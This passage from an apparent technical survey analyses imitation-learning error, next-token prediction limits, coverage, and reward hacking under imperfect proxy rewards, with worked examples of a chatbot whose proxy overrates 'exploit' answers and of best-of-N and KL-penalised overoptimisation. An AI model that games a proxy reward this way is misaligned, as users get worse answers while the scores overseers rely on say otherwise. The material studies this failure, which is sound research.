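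Continuous actions such as steering angles are different because a copied angle almost never matches the expert's exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that error can then grow exponentially with the horizon, even when the prediction problem itself is ordinary, and longer demonstrations don't help.

### When every available model is slightly wrong

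No language model can represent the distribution of all text on the internet exactly, and a small model that learns from a large one can't match it everywhere. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, asked what happens to long sequences under this kind of misspecification. They measure error by the squared Hellinger distance between two distributions over whole sequences,

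D²(P, Q) = ½ Σ (√P(y) − √Q(y))²,

which is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no sequence in common. (Rohatgi and colleagues leave out the ½, which changes only constants.) If D² is small, the two distributions earn similar rewards: for any reward between 0 and 1, the averages differ by at most √(2D²).

The approximation ratio C compares the learned model π̂ with the best one in the class:

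D²(π̂, expert) ≤ C × min D²(π, expert) + an error that vanishes as n grows.

With C = 1 and unlimited data, the learner would do as well as the best available model. Next-token prediction with log loss can do far worse. Rohatgi and colleagues construct problems in which the best model has a squared error of at most ε², but the trained model has a squared error of order min(1, ε²H), however much data it is trained on. With ε² = 0.001 and H = 1,000, the best model is nearly perfect, but the trained model's error is a constant fraction of the maximum.

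The example below uses those numbers in one of their constructions. Every correct answer has 1,000 tokens, and the learner must choose between two models.

| | Share of prompts | Correct answer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy prompts | 30.6% | all a's | always right | always right |
| Ordinary prompts | 69.3% | all a's | always right | first token wrong 20% of the time |
| Rare prompts | 0.1% | all b's | picks a or b at random for each token | always right |
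| Average log loss | | | 0.693 | 0.155 |
| Wrong answers | | | 0.1% | 13.9% |
| Squared Hellinger distance | | | 0.001 | 0.073 |

Training picks model B, even though its squared error is 73 times as large as model A's. On a rare prompt, model A gives each correct token a probability of ½. The user loses only one answer, but the log loss adds up over all 1,000 tokens in it, to 1,000 × log 2 = 693. If the shares of prompts stayed the same but the answers had 223 tokens or fewer, training would pick model A.

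How large the ratio can get also depends on how small the models' probabilities can be. If every model in the class gives each token at least 1/W of the expert's probability for it, training several models on separate parts of the data and choosing among them can hold the ratio to about H log W. If a model can give probability zero to a token that occurs, its loss is infinite, and the ratio has no upper limit. When the expert is a model with readable probabilities, mixing a little of them into the learner's predictions during training avoids this problem.

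### What a better training method could achieve

A constant approximation ratio is possible in principle for any class of models. Rohatgi and colleagues obtain it with the ρ-estimator, a statistical method that compares two models by the ratio of the probabilities they assign to a whole sequence. It applies a function bounded between −1 and 1 to this ratio, so that a single sequence with an extreme ratio can't dominate the comparison. In the example, the rare prompts count against model A by 0.001 and the ordinary ones count in its favor by 0.039, so the method selects model A. However, the method has to find the model that does best against its strongest competitor, which is impractical for a large class.

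Rohatgi and colleagues prove a limit on any method that adds up separate losses for each token, which they call the next-token prediction barrier. On some problems, such a method's squared error is at least on the order of H times the best model's, where H is the sequence length, even with unlimited data. The proof uses a class of models with separate parameters for each step, unlike a transformer, and the best model in that class has a squared error of only 2^(−H). For 20 tokens that is about one in a million, so an error 20 times larger would still be tiny. The proof therefore establishes how large the ratio between the errors can be, but not that every such method must fail badly in practice.

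Even fast algorithms that look at whole sequences face a limit on the ratio they can guarantee, at least for autoregressive linear models. These models choose each token with probability proportional to exp(θ·φ), where φ is a fixed list of features of the text so far and θ holds the learned weights. The last layer of a transformer works in much the same way, but a transformer also learns the features. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that even for linear models, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a ratio of e^((log H)^(1−c)) for any fixed c > 0, provided that learning parities with noise, a standard problem in cryptography, is as hard as cryptographers believe. That ratio grows more slowly than every positive power of H, so the result does not rule out a ratio of √H.

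More computation can lower the ratio, at least for linear models with only two possible tokens. Learning blocks of K tokens together lowers it to order H/K. With H = 1,000 and blocks of 10, the ratio falls from order 1,000 to order 100. However, the data and computing time needed grow exponentially with the block size. If K = H^(1/3), as in this example, the time is roughly e^(H^(2/3)), or e¹⁰⁰ before constants and logarithmic factors.

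### Does lower cross-entropy mean better results after further training?

A training choice that makes a model worse for direct use can still make it better for a later step that selects among its answers. Model B is the worse choice for a user who takes the first answer. But if the model gets five tries and a checker can recognise correct answers, Model B fails on only 0.02% of prompts, because each try at an ordinary prompt succeeds about 80% of the time. Model A still fails on 0.1%, because it has almost no chance of writing 1,000 b's in a row.

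Developers usually do train a language model further after next-token prediction. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, cite several experiments in which a better next-token predictor did not end up stronger after this further training. They propose a different measure, the coverage profile:

Cov_N = the probability that π_D(y)/π̂(y) ≥ N,

where y is an answer from the data distribution π_D. It is the share of the data's answers that the model gives at least N times less often than the data does. If those answers are good ones, best-of-N with a reliable checker fails about this often, up to constants.

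KL divergence averages the log of the same ratio and differs from cross-entropy only by a constant. A few answers with enormous ratios can dominate that average. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is of a special kind and the training set has 500 examples. The set has a 61% chance of containing none of that kind. If it contains none, a model that copies the observed frequencies gives that kind probability zero, which makes the KL divergence infinite even though the model covers 99.9% of the data's answers.

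KL divergence bounds coverage, since Cov_N ≤ KL/(log N − 1), but the bound quickly becomes useless as the divergence grows. Using it to guarantee that Cov_N is at most 10% takes about 60,000 tries when the divergence is 1 and 1.3 billion when it is 2. The divergence of a whole sequence tends to grow with the sequence's length. Chen and colleagues prove that this divergence can be at least H/(4n) even for a linear model with a single parameter.

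Coverage need not grow in this way. For a finite model class that contains the data distribution, Chen and colleagues' main theorem implies that maximum likelihood gives a Cov_N of order log(|Π|/δ)/n, with no explicit dependence on H. Each training answer whose probability a model underestimates by a factor of N lowers the model's log-likelihood by at least log N, so a model with many such answers can't be the best fit. The result isn't limited to linear models.

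An experiment on small transformers found the same contrast. The models learned from 512,000 examples to find paths through graphs with 8, 16 or 24 intermediate layers. In 94% of the graphs, only one path was valid. In another 5%, half of the layers had a fork, and the rule for choosing a branch was too hard to learn. KL divergence at the end of training rose in proportion to the number of layers, while the coverage profile stayed the same. Guessing at every fork would produce this pattern. The hard graphs would add 0.14 to the divergence with 8 layers and 0.42 with 24, but for N up to 16 they would leave 5% of graphs uncovered at every length.

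In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a model for 50,000 steps on graphs with four valid paths. One rule determined the correct path in 90% of the graphs and the opposite rule determined it in the rest, but the model could not tell the two kinds of graph apart. KL divergence kept falling, while coverage was best partway through and then got worse as the model neglected the rarer rule. The two measures predicted success about equally well when the model had few tries, but coverage predicted it better when the model had many.

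A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose the model always follows one of the two rules but can't tell which one applies.

| Model's choice | Log loss | Success in 1 try | Success in 8 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each rule half the time | 0.69 | 50% | 99.6% |
| Common rule 90% of the time | 0.33 | 82% | 95.7% |

Cross-entropy favours the second model, which is the right choice for a user who wants one answer, but a developer who plans to sample many answers and check them should prefer the first.

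Developers can't compute the coverage profile directly because they don't know the data distribution, π_D, so Chen and colleagues suggest a tournament between saved versions of the model. Each version is compared with every rival by counting the held-out answers to which the rival assigns at least N times as much probability. The version whose highest count is lowest wins. In the fine-tuning experiment, the tournament picked better versions than choosing the lowest KL divergence did, and its guarantee holds even if none of the candidates matches π_D.

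The theorem about maximum likelihood assumes that training finds the best-fitting model, which ordinary gradient descent may not do. For linear models, Chen and colleagues prove that a single pass of stochastic gradient descent can leave a coverage error of order H/(T log N) after T steps. Some prompts have gradients that grow with the length of the answer, so they need a small learning rate, which makes learning on other prompts too slow. Dividing each batch's gradient by its magnitude removes the dependence on H. Chen and colleagues suspect that the optimiser Adam has a similar benefit but have not proved it.

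## How much true reward can be lost when the reward is slightly wrong?

A policy that copies an expert loses reward through its own mistakes. A policy that maximises a proxy reward can carry out its training perfectly and still lose true reward, because the proxy is wrong. In the simplest case, the proxy scores every answer to within e of its true reward. Let π★ be the policy with the highest true reward and π̂ the policy with the highest proxy reward. A standard identity, restated in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (2026), splits the regret into three parts:

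J(π★) − J(π̂) = [J(π★) − Ĵ(π★)] + [Ĵ(π★) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)].

The first bracket is the amount by which the proxy underestimates the best policy's true reward, and the last is the amount by which it overestimates the true reward of π̂. Neither can exceed e. The middle bracket can't be positive, because no policy has a higher proxy reward than π̂. Regret is therefore at most 2e.

No bound smaller than 2e holds in general. Suppose e = 0.1 and there are two answers. The first is worth 0.60 but the proxy scores it at 0.50, and the second is worth 0.41 but the proxy scores it at 0.51. Maximising the proxy picks the second answer and loses 0.19, and slightly different numbers can bring the loss as close to 0.2 as desired. Such a loss requires two answers of similar quality and errors in opposite directions. If the best answer is worth more than every other answer by over 2e, the proxy still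 ranks it first and the loss is zero.

Tasks with many steps usually multiply the reward at step t by γᵗ, where γ is a discount factor below 1. An error of e at every step then changes a policy's total by at most e(1 + γ + γ² + …) = e/(1 − γ), so regret is at most 2e/(1 − γ). The loss comes just as close to this bound if the policy chooses between the same two answers at every step. With γ = 0.99 and e = 0.01, the bound is 2, while a policy that earned a reward of 1 at every step would collect 100. As a share of the largest possible total, the loss is no greater than for a single decision.

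Errors in predicting what an action will lead to are much more expensive. The simulation lemma, which *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) restates and sharpens, says that the estimated value of a policy is wrong by at most

e/(1 − γ) + γτ/(2(1 − γ)²),

where τ is the largest total error in the probabilities of the next state. With γ = 0.99 and both errors at 0.01, the reward term is 1 and the prediction term is 49.5. The sharpened lemma lowers the prediction term to about 33.

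### From error everywhere to error on average

In practice, developers usually know only an average error. Let ε be the average of |r̂(y) − r(y)| over the base policy's answers, and let M(π) be the largest value of π(y)/π₀(y). For any policy π,

|Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≤ Σ π(y) |r̂(y) − r(y)| = Σ π₀(y) · [π(y)/π₀(y)] · |r̂(y) − r(y)| ≤ M(π) ε.

Applying this to the first and last brackets shows that the regret is at most (M(π★) + M(π̂)) ε. The chatbot with three kinds of answer comes close to this bound. Its best policy always gives good answers, and the policy that maximises the proxy always gives exploits.

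| Part of the regret | Actual value | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| Underrating of "always good" | 0 | 2.04 × 0.01 = 0.02 |
| Proxy reward of "always good" minus that of "always exploit" | −0.2 | 0 |
| Overrating of "always exploit" | 1 | 100 × 0.01 = 1 |
| Regret | 0.8 | 1.02 |

The coverage factor of 100 turns an average error of 0.01 into an error of 1. If a developer measures mean squared error instead, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds each of the two errors by √(C(π) × mean squared error), where C(π) is the coverage coefficient. For the exploit policy, this bound is √(100 × 0.01) = 1. To keep the overrating below 0.05, the mean absolute error would have to be below 0.0005, or the mean squared error below 0.000025.

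The loss depends on how well the data covers the best policy as well as the trained one. In an example from *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026), a safe action pays 0.5 on average and a second action pays 0.9, but the data never includes the second action and the model predicts that it pays 0.1. The trained policy picks the safe action, which the data covers perfectly, and loses 0.4. The model can also overestimate an action. Suppose a risky action pays 0.1, the model predicts 0.9, and the action makes up one in a thousand data points. The average error is then only 0.0008, but the policy takes the risky action and again loses 0.4. Making that action rarer in the data lowers the average error without lowering the loss.

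A reward error that is the same for every answer to a prompt is harmless, so *Pointwise or Pairwise* subtracts from each reward the average reward of the base policy's answers to that prompt, and bounds regret using the error that remains. A reward model trained on differences between answers to the same prompt doesn't have to learn the part of the reward that those answers share. In the paper's bound for a finite set of models, training on differences removes the approximation error if the models' only limitation is that they can't express this shared part.

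A developer can compare the probabilities that π̂ and π₀ assign to an answer only after training has produced π̂. A guarantee made before training has to hold for every policy that training might produce, and for language models the worst-case coverage coefficient is enormous. If the base policy assigns probability ½ to each successive token of a certain 100-token answer, a policy that always gives that answer has a coverage coefficient of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

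### Does a low test error guarantee low regret?

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, study what they call an error–regret mismatch, in which a reward model has low error on its data distribution but leads to a policy with high regret. They prove that a sufficiently low error rules out the mismatch, but that for any fixed error, some realistic data distributions allow it.

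Let D be the distribution of situations and actions in the data. Fluri and colleagues divide the proxy's average error under D by the range of the true reward. They divide regret by the gap between the best and worst policies, so the worst policy has a regret of 1. They call D safe for an error ε and a regret L if every proxy with an error of at most ε leads to a regret below L, no matter which of the proxy's optimal policies training finds.

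If D gives every action in every situation a positive probability, then for any L there is an ε small enough to make D safe. Let d be the probability of the rarest combination of situation and action. No single error can exceed ε/d, because a larger one would by itself push the average error above ε. By the uniform bound, the regret for one decision is then at most 2ε/d, so any ε below dL/2 makes D safe.

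In the chatbot example d is 0.01, so an error below 0.0005 guarantees a regret below 0.1. The exact threshold is higher, at 0.01. The smallest error that can make the chatbot fail raises the exploit's score to that of a good answer, which requires an error equal to the full range of the true reward on 1% of the data. Every proxy with a scaled error below 0.01 therefore leads to good answers, while an error of 0.01 allows the worst possible policy. The proxy in the example has a scaled error of 0.0125.

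The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of possible answers grows, because d can't exceed one divided by that number. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can write about 10⁴⁷ ten-token answers, so d is at most about 10⁻⁴⁷, and no test could confirm an error anywhere near that small.

The negative result applies when, for a given ε, some policy has a regret of at least L but the situations and actions it visits make up less than a fraction ε of the data. We can then build a proxy that gives the maximum reward wherever this policy goes and equals the true reward everywhere else. The proxy's scaled error is below ε, because it is wrong on less than that fraction of the data and never by more than the full reward range. The bad policy earns the maximum proxy reward at every step, so no policy scores higher on the proxy, and D is unsafe.

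Choosing the data more carefully doesn't always help. If there are more than 1/ε bad policies and no two of them ever take the same action in the same situation, then any data distribution D gives at least one of them a share below ε, so every data distribution is unsafe. With an error of 1%, 101 such policies are enough, and a chatbot can word a harmful answer in far more ways than that.

The two results are compatible because a low enough error gives a guarantee for a given dataset, but a developer who chooses an acceptable error before seeing the data has no guarantee. The negative result is about the worst case and proves that the test can't rule out a harmful proxy, not that training would produce one. The constructed proxy can score 100 wordings of an insult correctly and one more wrongly, a mistake that a neural network that generalises well would probably avoid. Restricting which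 reward models are allowed can therefore restore a guarantee. For example, if the true reward and every candidate proxy are proportional to the number of correct steps in an answer, an error of 0.01 on answers with one correct step means an error of 0.03 on answers with three, however rare those are.

### Does a penalty for leaving the base policy help?

Training with the usual KL penalty of weight λ aims for a policy that gives each answer y a probability proportional to π₀(y) exp(r̂(y)/λ). With λ = 0.2, the chatbot gives exploits only 5% of the time and its true reward is 0.73, compared with 0.49 for the base policy and 0 without a penalty.

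Fluri and colleagues prove that the mismatch persists under regularisation. If exploits in the example were ten times rarer, at 0.1% of the base policy's answers, the proxy could give them a reward of 10 with the same average error. With λ also unchanged, the factor exp(10/0.2) is about 5 × 10²¹, so the trained chatbot gives almost nothing but exploits. They prove a similar result for RLHF, in which the compared answers come from the base policy. This result requires only that every prompt has at least one bad answer that the base policy gives rarely enough.

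This failure depends on how large the proxy's scores can be. If the developer caps them at 1, the rarer exploits make up only 0.5% of the trained policy's answers. For any proxy between 0 and 1, the penalty keeps π(y)/π₀(y) below e^(1/λ), so the overrating is at most e^(1/λ) ε. With λ = 1, this bound is 0.027 in the example, but the chatbot's true reward rises only to 0.58. With λ = 0.2, e^(1/λ) is 148, which makes the bound too large to guarantee anything.

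In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) likewise find that the outcome depends on how often very large errors occur. If the error is light-tailed (large values are extremely rare), policies trained with a weak enough KL penalty can reach arbitrarily high true reward. If it is heavy-tailed, some policies gain arbitrarily high proxy reward while earning no more true reward than the base policy. The reward models that Kwa et al. measured were consistent with light tails, but they warn that future sources of reward may not be.

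A penalty also limits the harm from underrating. *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (2025) bounds how well the proxy-trained policy covers the policy that the true reward would produce under the same penalty. The coverage coefficient is at most the square of the average of exp(|r − r̂|/λ) over the true-reward policy's answers. For the original chatbot with λ = 0.2, this bound is 1.11, close to the ideal value of 1. The proxy-trained chatbot therefore still gives the answers that a correct reward would favour, and its remaining problem is the exploits it adds.

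### When the proxy leaves something out

Many proxies are wrong because the designer has left out something that people value. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models the world as a list of attributes that all contribute to true utility but compete for limited resources, and the proxy depends on only some of them. In the paper's example, a recommender system affects advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention and limited screen space. The designer rewards only revenue and engagement quality. The table uses illustrative starting values.

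| State | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Highest true utility | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Highest proxy | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute outside the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the system could lower it and spend the freed resources on an attribute that the proxy rewards. The loss in the table is small because diversity and well-being cannot fall below zero.

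Their main theorem gives two conditions under which optimising any fixed proxy that omits some attribute eventually pushes true utility below any given level. First, for any level of utility, the feasible states at or above that level must form a bounded region, so that pushing the world too far in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Second, at least one attribute outside the proxy must be able to fall far enough. If the first condition fails, some incomplete proxy can be optimised without this guaranteed loss.

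An example with two attributes is enough to show what each assumption does. An attribute with value s contributes 1 − e⁻ˢ to utility, so each further gain matters less and each further loss matters more. The two values can add up to at most 0, and the reward includes only the first. Both start at 0, where utility is 0.

| Change to the model | Final utility |
|---|---|
| Second attribute can fall to −5 | −146 |
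| Second attribute can fall to −3 | −18 |
| Second attribute can fall only to −0.5 | −0.26 |
| Each attribute contributes s instead, with any floor | 0 |

Leaving an attribute out of the proxy is therefore disastrous only if the attribute competes with the rewarded ones, it can fall far, and people mind its loss more than they value the corresponding gain.

The theorem also assumes that the proxy stays fixed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that regular updates can help, provided the system doesn't waste resources and doesn't move too far between updates. The designer should reward the attributes that add the most utility per unit of the scarce resource. At the start of the recommender example, revenue and engagement each add 0.5 per unit and the other two attributes each add 0.07, so the designer's proxy is a good initial choice. When all four attributes are at 5, they add equal utility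 per unit, and the designer should stop optimizing. If the system can waste resources, it could destroy an attribute outside the proxy for a tiny gain in revenue, and the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately.

Another remedy is to hold the omitted attributes constant, so that any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is an equal gain in true utility. Combining this with updates to the proxy, each rewarding only the most and least sensitive attributes, leads to the best feasible state. But a designer who can't list everything people value may also be unable to tell a machine what to leave alone.

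Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, reach a similar conclusion without assuming that the proxy leaves out particular attributes. Their agent knows its environment and maximises a fixed reward that depends only on outcomes. In the settings they consider, nearly all outcomes are worth about zero, much less than the present state of the world. A robot that acts at random falls over and changes little, while a highly capable robot that maximises an arbitrary reward reshapes the world into something people don't want. Under their conditions, specifying a safe reward would take an impractically large amount of information about what people want. They also prove that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still produces valuable outcomes. The argument depends on the objective staying fixed and on most distant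 outcomes being bad, and the second assumption is hard to check for a real system.

### Agents that are scored on only some qualities

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies an older economic result that workers neglect tasks their employer can't measure. An agent divides a fixed budget of effort among N qualities, and the evaluation covers K of them. More effort always improves a quality, with diminishing returns. The agent gives weight a to the evaluation and 1 − a to what the designer wants, so it undervalues every unmeasured quality relative to the measured ones. Wang and Huang prove that the agent never puts more effort into an unmeasured quality than the designer would want, and that the designer always loses something.

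The amount of true reward lost depends on a. Suppose two qualities matter equally, each is equal to the square root of the effort spent on it, and the evaluation covers only one of them.

| Weight on the evaluation | Effort on the measured quality | Effort on the other | Loss of true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 20% | 5% |
| 0.9 | 99% | 1% | 23% |
| 1 | 100% | 0 | 29% |

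The loss comes from wrong or missing weights, and reducing quality to a single number need not cause it. If a single score added the two qualities with the correct weights, an agent that maximised it would divide its effort perfectly. Wang and Huang present the loss as a consequence of any evaluation with fewer dimensions than true quality, but their proof makes the stronger assumption that the evaluation ignores some qualities completely. They object that a single score controls only one direction in the space of qualities, but one direction is enough for an agent to maximise true value if it is the right one.

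The proof also assumes that each quality takes a separate effort. If careful reasoning improves both a measured and an unmeasured quality, rewarding the measured one also helps the unmeasured one. Wang and Huang accept that this overlap reduces the distortion, but argue that some remains unless the two qualities always change together.

Wang and Huang expect the problem to grow as agents gain tools, because each pair of tools can interact in a way that someone needs to check. If every pair does, 10 tools create at least 55 qualities to check, and 100 tools create at least 5,050. A team that can check five qualities per tool would cover up to 91% of them with 10 tools but only up to 10% with 100. Wang and Huang infer that the distortion must also grow. That inference needs a further assumption about how much the unchecked qualities matter, because a thousand unchecked interactions may matter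 less to the user than one checked result.

### How rare are proxies that never mislead?

A designer might hope for a proxy that is incomplete but never ranks a worse policy above a better one. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy and a true reward hackable if there are two policies π and π′ with

J(π) < J(π′) and Ĵ(π) > Ĵ(π′).

Raising the proxy reward can never lower the true reward if no policy scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. Over the set of all policies, a proxy provably has this property only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives all policies the same value.

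The proof is short when policies can choose between plans at random. If the rewards are unhackable and neither is constant, one policy is best on both and another is worst on both. Mixing these two in varying proportions produces every level of reward in between. Any third policy therefore matches one mixture on true reward and one on proxy reward. If these two mixtures differed, a mixture halfway between them would beat the third policy on one reward and lose to it on the other, which unhackability rules out. The two mixtures must be the same, and since this holds for every policy, both rewards give the same ranking. Skalse and colleagues extend the result to any set that contains all small variations of some policy, including the set of all nearly optimal policies.

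Even a tiny error makes a proxy hackable. Suppose the chatbot's proxy is exactly right except that it gives exploits 0.01 instead of 0. A policy that gives good answers 24.5% of the time and exploits otherwise has a true reward of 0.196 and a proxy reward of 0.204. A policy that always gives poor answers scores 0.2 on both, so the two rewards rank these policies in opposite orders. But choosing the first policy over the second loses only 0.004 of true reward, and maximising this proxy leads to good answers every time.

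Hackability therefore shows that a loss is possible, while the uniform bound limits its size. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves the corresponding result for models that predict what actions lead to, then relaxes the definition so that a disagreement over two policies counts only if the gap between them exceeds some tolerance on both sides. Applied to rewards, the relaxed definition makes accurate proxies acceptable. If a proxy is within e of the true reward everywhere, the two rewards can't rank a pair of policies in opposite orders with both gaps larger than e, because the gaps would add up to more than 2e, while the proxy's errors on the two policies add up to at most 2e.

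A distance between rewards should reflect how differently they rank policies. Multiplying a reward by 0.001 and by −0.001 gives two rewards that are almost equal numerically but rank all policies in opposite orders. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) removes differences that can't affect the ranking, then rescales both rewards and measures the distance between them. This distance is zero exactly when the rankings agree, and it bounds the worst-case regret from above and below, up to constants. On 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, one version had a correlation of 0.86 with regret, compared with 0.78 for two earlier measures. The calculation needs the true reward, so it is better suited to research than to checking a reward model in use.

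Simpler proxies can be unhackable if the set of policies is restricted. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that either cleans a room or doesn't, where cleaning the attic, bedroom or kitchen is worth 1 each. A proxy that rewards only the attic and bedroom is unhackable, because the room it leaves out is worth no more than either room it rewards. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which are worth more together. If the robot could choose rooms at random, the first proxy would be hackable too, because a 10% chance of cleaning the attic would have a higher proxy reward than certainly cleaning the kitchen, but a lower true reward.

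Skalse and colleagues stated that every finite set of policies with at least two different behaviours allows a non-constant, unhackable proxy that isn't equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* found that this needs the further condition that the policies' behaviours don't all lie on a single line. The behaviours of two policies always lie on a line, and any proxy that distinguishes between them either agrees with the true reward or reverses it.

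Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict, because it counts policies that training would almost never find. One example is a dishwashing robot that solves climate change, which earns a low proxy reward but a high true one. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a much weaker definition that compares only the base policy and the policy that maximises the proxy. A proxy is then unhackable if the trained policy doesn't lose true reward by gaining proxy reward, and the proxy in the three-answer chatbot example is still hackable. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) explains that the same comparison defines reward hacking for correlated proxies.

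## Why does harder optimisation of a proxy widen the gap?

Most training stops somewhere between the base policy and the policy that maximises the proxy. For the three-answer chatbot, going part of the way with a KL penalty gave a much higher true reward than going all the way. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being good once people make it a target. How the true reward changes along the way depends on its covariance with the proxy reward.

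### Why true reward can rise and then fall

With s = 1/λ as the optimisation pressure, training under the usual KL penalty aims for the policy

π_s(y) = π₀(y) exp(s r̂(y)) / Z(s),

where Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The derivative of log Z(s) is the current average proxy reward Ĵ(π_s), so raising s slightly changes each probability at the rate

dπ_s(y)/ds = π_s(y) (r̂(y) − Ĵ(π_s)).

Answers that score above the current average become more common and the others become rarer. Multiplying both sides by r(y) and adding up over answers gives

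dJ(π_s)/ds = Σ π_s(y) (r̂(y) − Ĵ(π_s)) r(y) = Cov(r, r̂),

with the covariance taken under the current policy π_s. The same steps with r̂ in place of r show that proxy reward rises at the rate Var(r̂), which is never negative. The gap Ĵ − J therefore grows at the rate Cov(r̂ − r, r̂). It widens whenever the answers with higher proxy scores also tend to be the more overrated ones.

| Pressure s | Exploits | Proxy reward | True reward | Correlation of the two rewards |
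|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 5% | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.26 |
| 5.9 | 6% | 0.80 | 0.74 | about 0 |
| 10 | 13% | 0.82 | 0.69 | −0.88 |
| 20 | 53% | 0.91 | 0.38 | −1.00 |

At s = 0, nearly all the variation is between poor and good answers, which the proxy ranks correctly. By s = 10, only 0.2% of answers are poor. The remaining variation is between good answers and exploits, and the proxy wrongly ranks the exploits higher. True reward peaks where the covariance between proxy and true reward crosses zero, near s = 5.9, and falls below its starting value at about s = 17.

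The chatbot's proxy easily meets Laidlaw and colleagues' condition of a positive correlation under the base policy. By the identity, this condition guarantees only that the first small step of optimisation helps. Whether each later step helps depends on the correlation under a policy that the developer has not yet sampled from.

### The best-of-N curve

Best-of-N returns a poor answer only if all N draws are poor, which has probability 0.5^N. It returns an exploit unless all N draws avoid one, which has probability 0.99^N. In the remaining cases it returns a good answer, so the expected true reward is

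0.8 (0.99^N − 0.5^N) + 0.2 (0.5^N) = 0.8 (0.99^N) − 0.6 (0.5^N).

| N | Exploits | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.502 | 0.492 |
| 2 | 2% | 0.654 | 0.634 |
| 6 | 6% | 0.802 | 0.744 |
| 20 | 18% | 0.836 | 0.654 |
| 49 | 39% | 0.878 | 0.489 |
| 100 | 63% | 0.927 | 0.293 |
| 500 | 99% | 0.999 | 0.005 |

True reward peaks at N = 6, and from N = 49 the chatbot does worse than it would by giving its first answer. The second term of the formula halves with every extra draw, so most of the benefit arrives in the first few draws, while the harm builds up over about a hundred. If exploits were ten times rarer, at 0.1% of answers, a developer would have much more room for error in choosing N. The peak would move only from 6 to 9, but true reward would stay above its starting value until N = 472.

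*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) derives a general form of the identity that covers best-of-N. Let u be an answer's proxy rank, the share of the base policy's answers that score lower. If there are no ties, best-of-N picks rank u with density N u^(N−1), and true reward changes with N at the rate Cov(r, log u). Raising N concentrates the choice on the highest ranks. At N = 100, half of the chosen answers come from the top 0.7% of ranks, so the proxy's accuracy on the other 99.3% matters much less than it does at small N.

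Khalaf and colleagues describe four possible shapes for the curve, so it doesn't have to rise and then fall. Changing the true rewards in the chatbot example produces all four, even though the proxy ranks the three groups of answers in the same order throughout.

| True reward of the bottom 50%, next 49% and top 1% | N = 1 | N = 5 | N = 100 | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.86 | keeps rising |
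| 0.2, 0.8, 0 | 0.49 | 0.74 | 0.29 | rises, then falls |
| 0.5, 0.2, 1 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.71 | falls, then rises |
| 0.8, 0.2, 0 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.07 | keeps falling |

In the third case a developer who tried only small values of N would wrongly conclude that the proxy was useless.

Expected true reward can change direction more than once as N, the number of sampled answers, grows, although Khalaf and colleagues state that the curve has at most one turning point for any bounded true reward. Suppose answers are worth 1 if their proxy rank lies between 0 and 0.3 or between 0.9 and 0.99, and 0 otherwise. The expected true reward is then 0.3^N + 0.99^N − 0.9^N, which falls from 0.39 at N = 1 to 0.26 at N = 2, rises to 0.71 at N = 25 and then falls towards 0. The curve does have at most one turning point if true reward itself changes direction at most once as proxy rank rises. Without that assumption,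 a drop in true reward doesn't prove that N has passed its best value.

### Normal errors and heavy-tailed errors

The chatbot's rewards are bounded. For rewards with no upper limit, write the proxy as r̂ = r + x, where x is the error, and suppose first that r and x are independent and normally distributed with mean 0. Then answers with proxy reward t have an average true reward of

t × Var(r) / (Var(r) + Var(x)),

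a formula that Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) prove in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. If both variances are 1, half of every gain in proxy reward is real. Best-of-100 has an average proxy reward of 3.5 and a true reward of 1.8, and best-of-10,000 raises these to 5.4 and 2.7. The gap keeps widening, but the user keeps gaining too.

The covariance identity gives the same result for a policy under a KL penalty. Reweighting a normal distribution by exp(s r̂) shifts its mean without changing the variances or covariance, so true reward rises linearly with s, as J = s Var(r). The KL divergence is s² Var(r̂)/2, so true reward grows in proportion to the square root of the divergence and never decreases.

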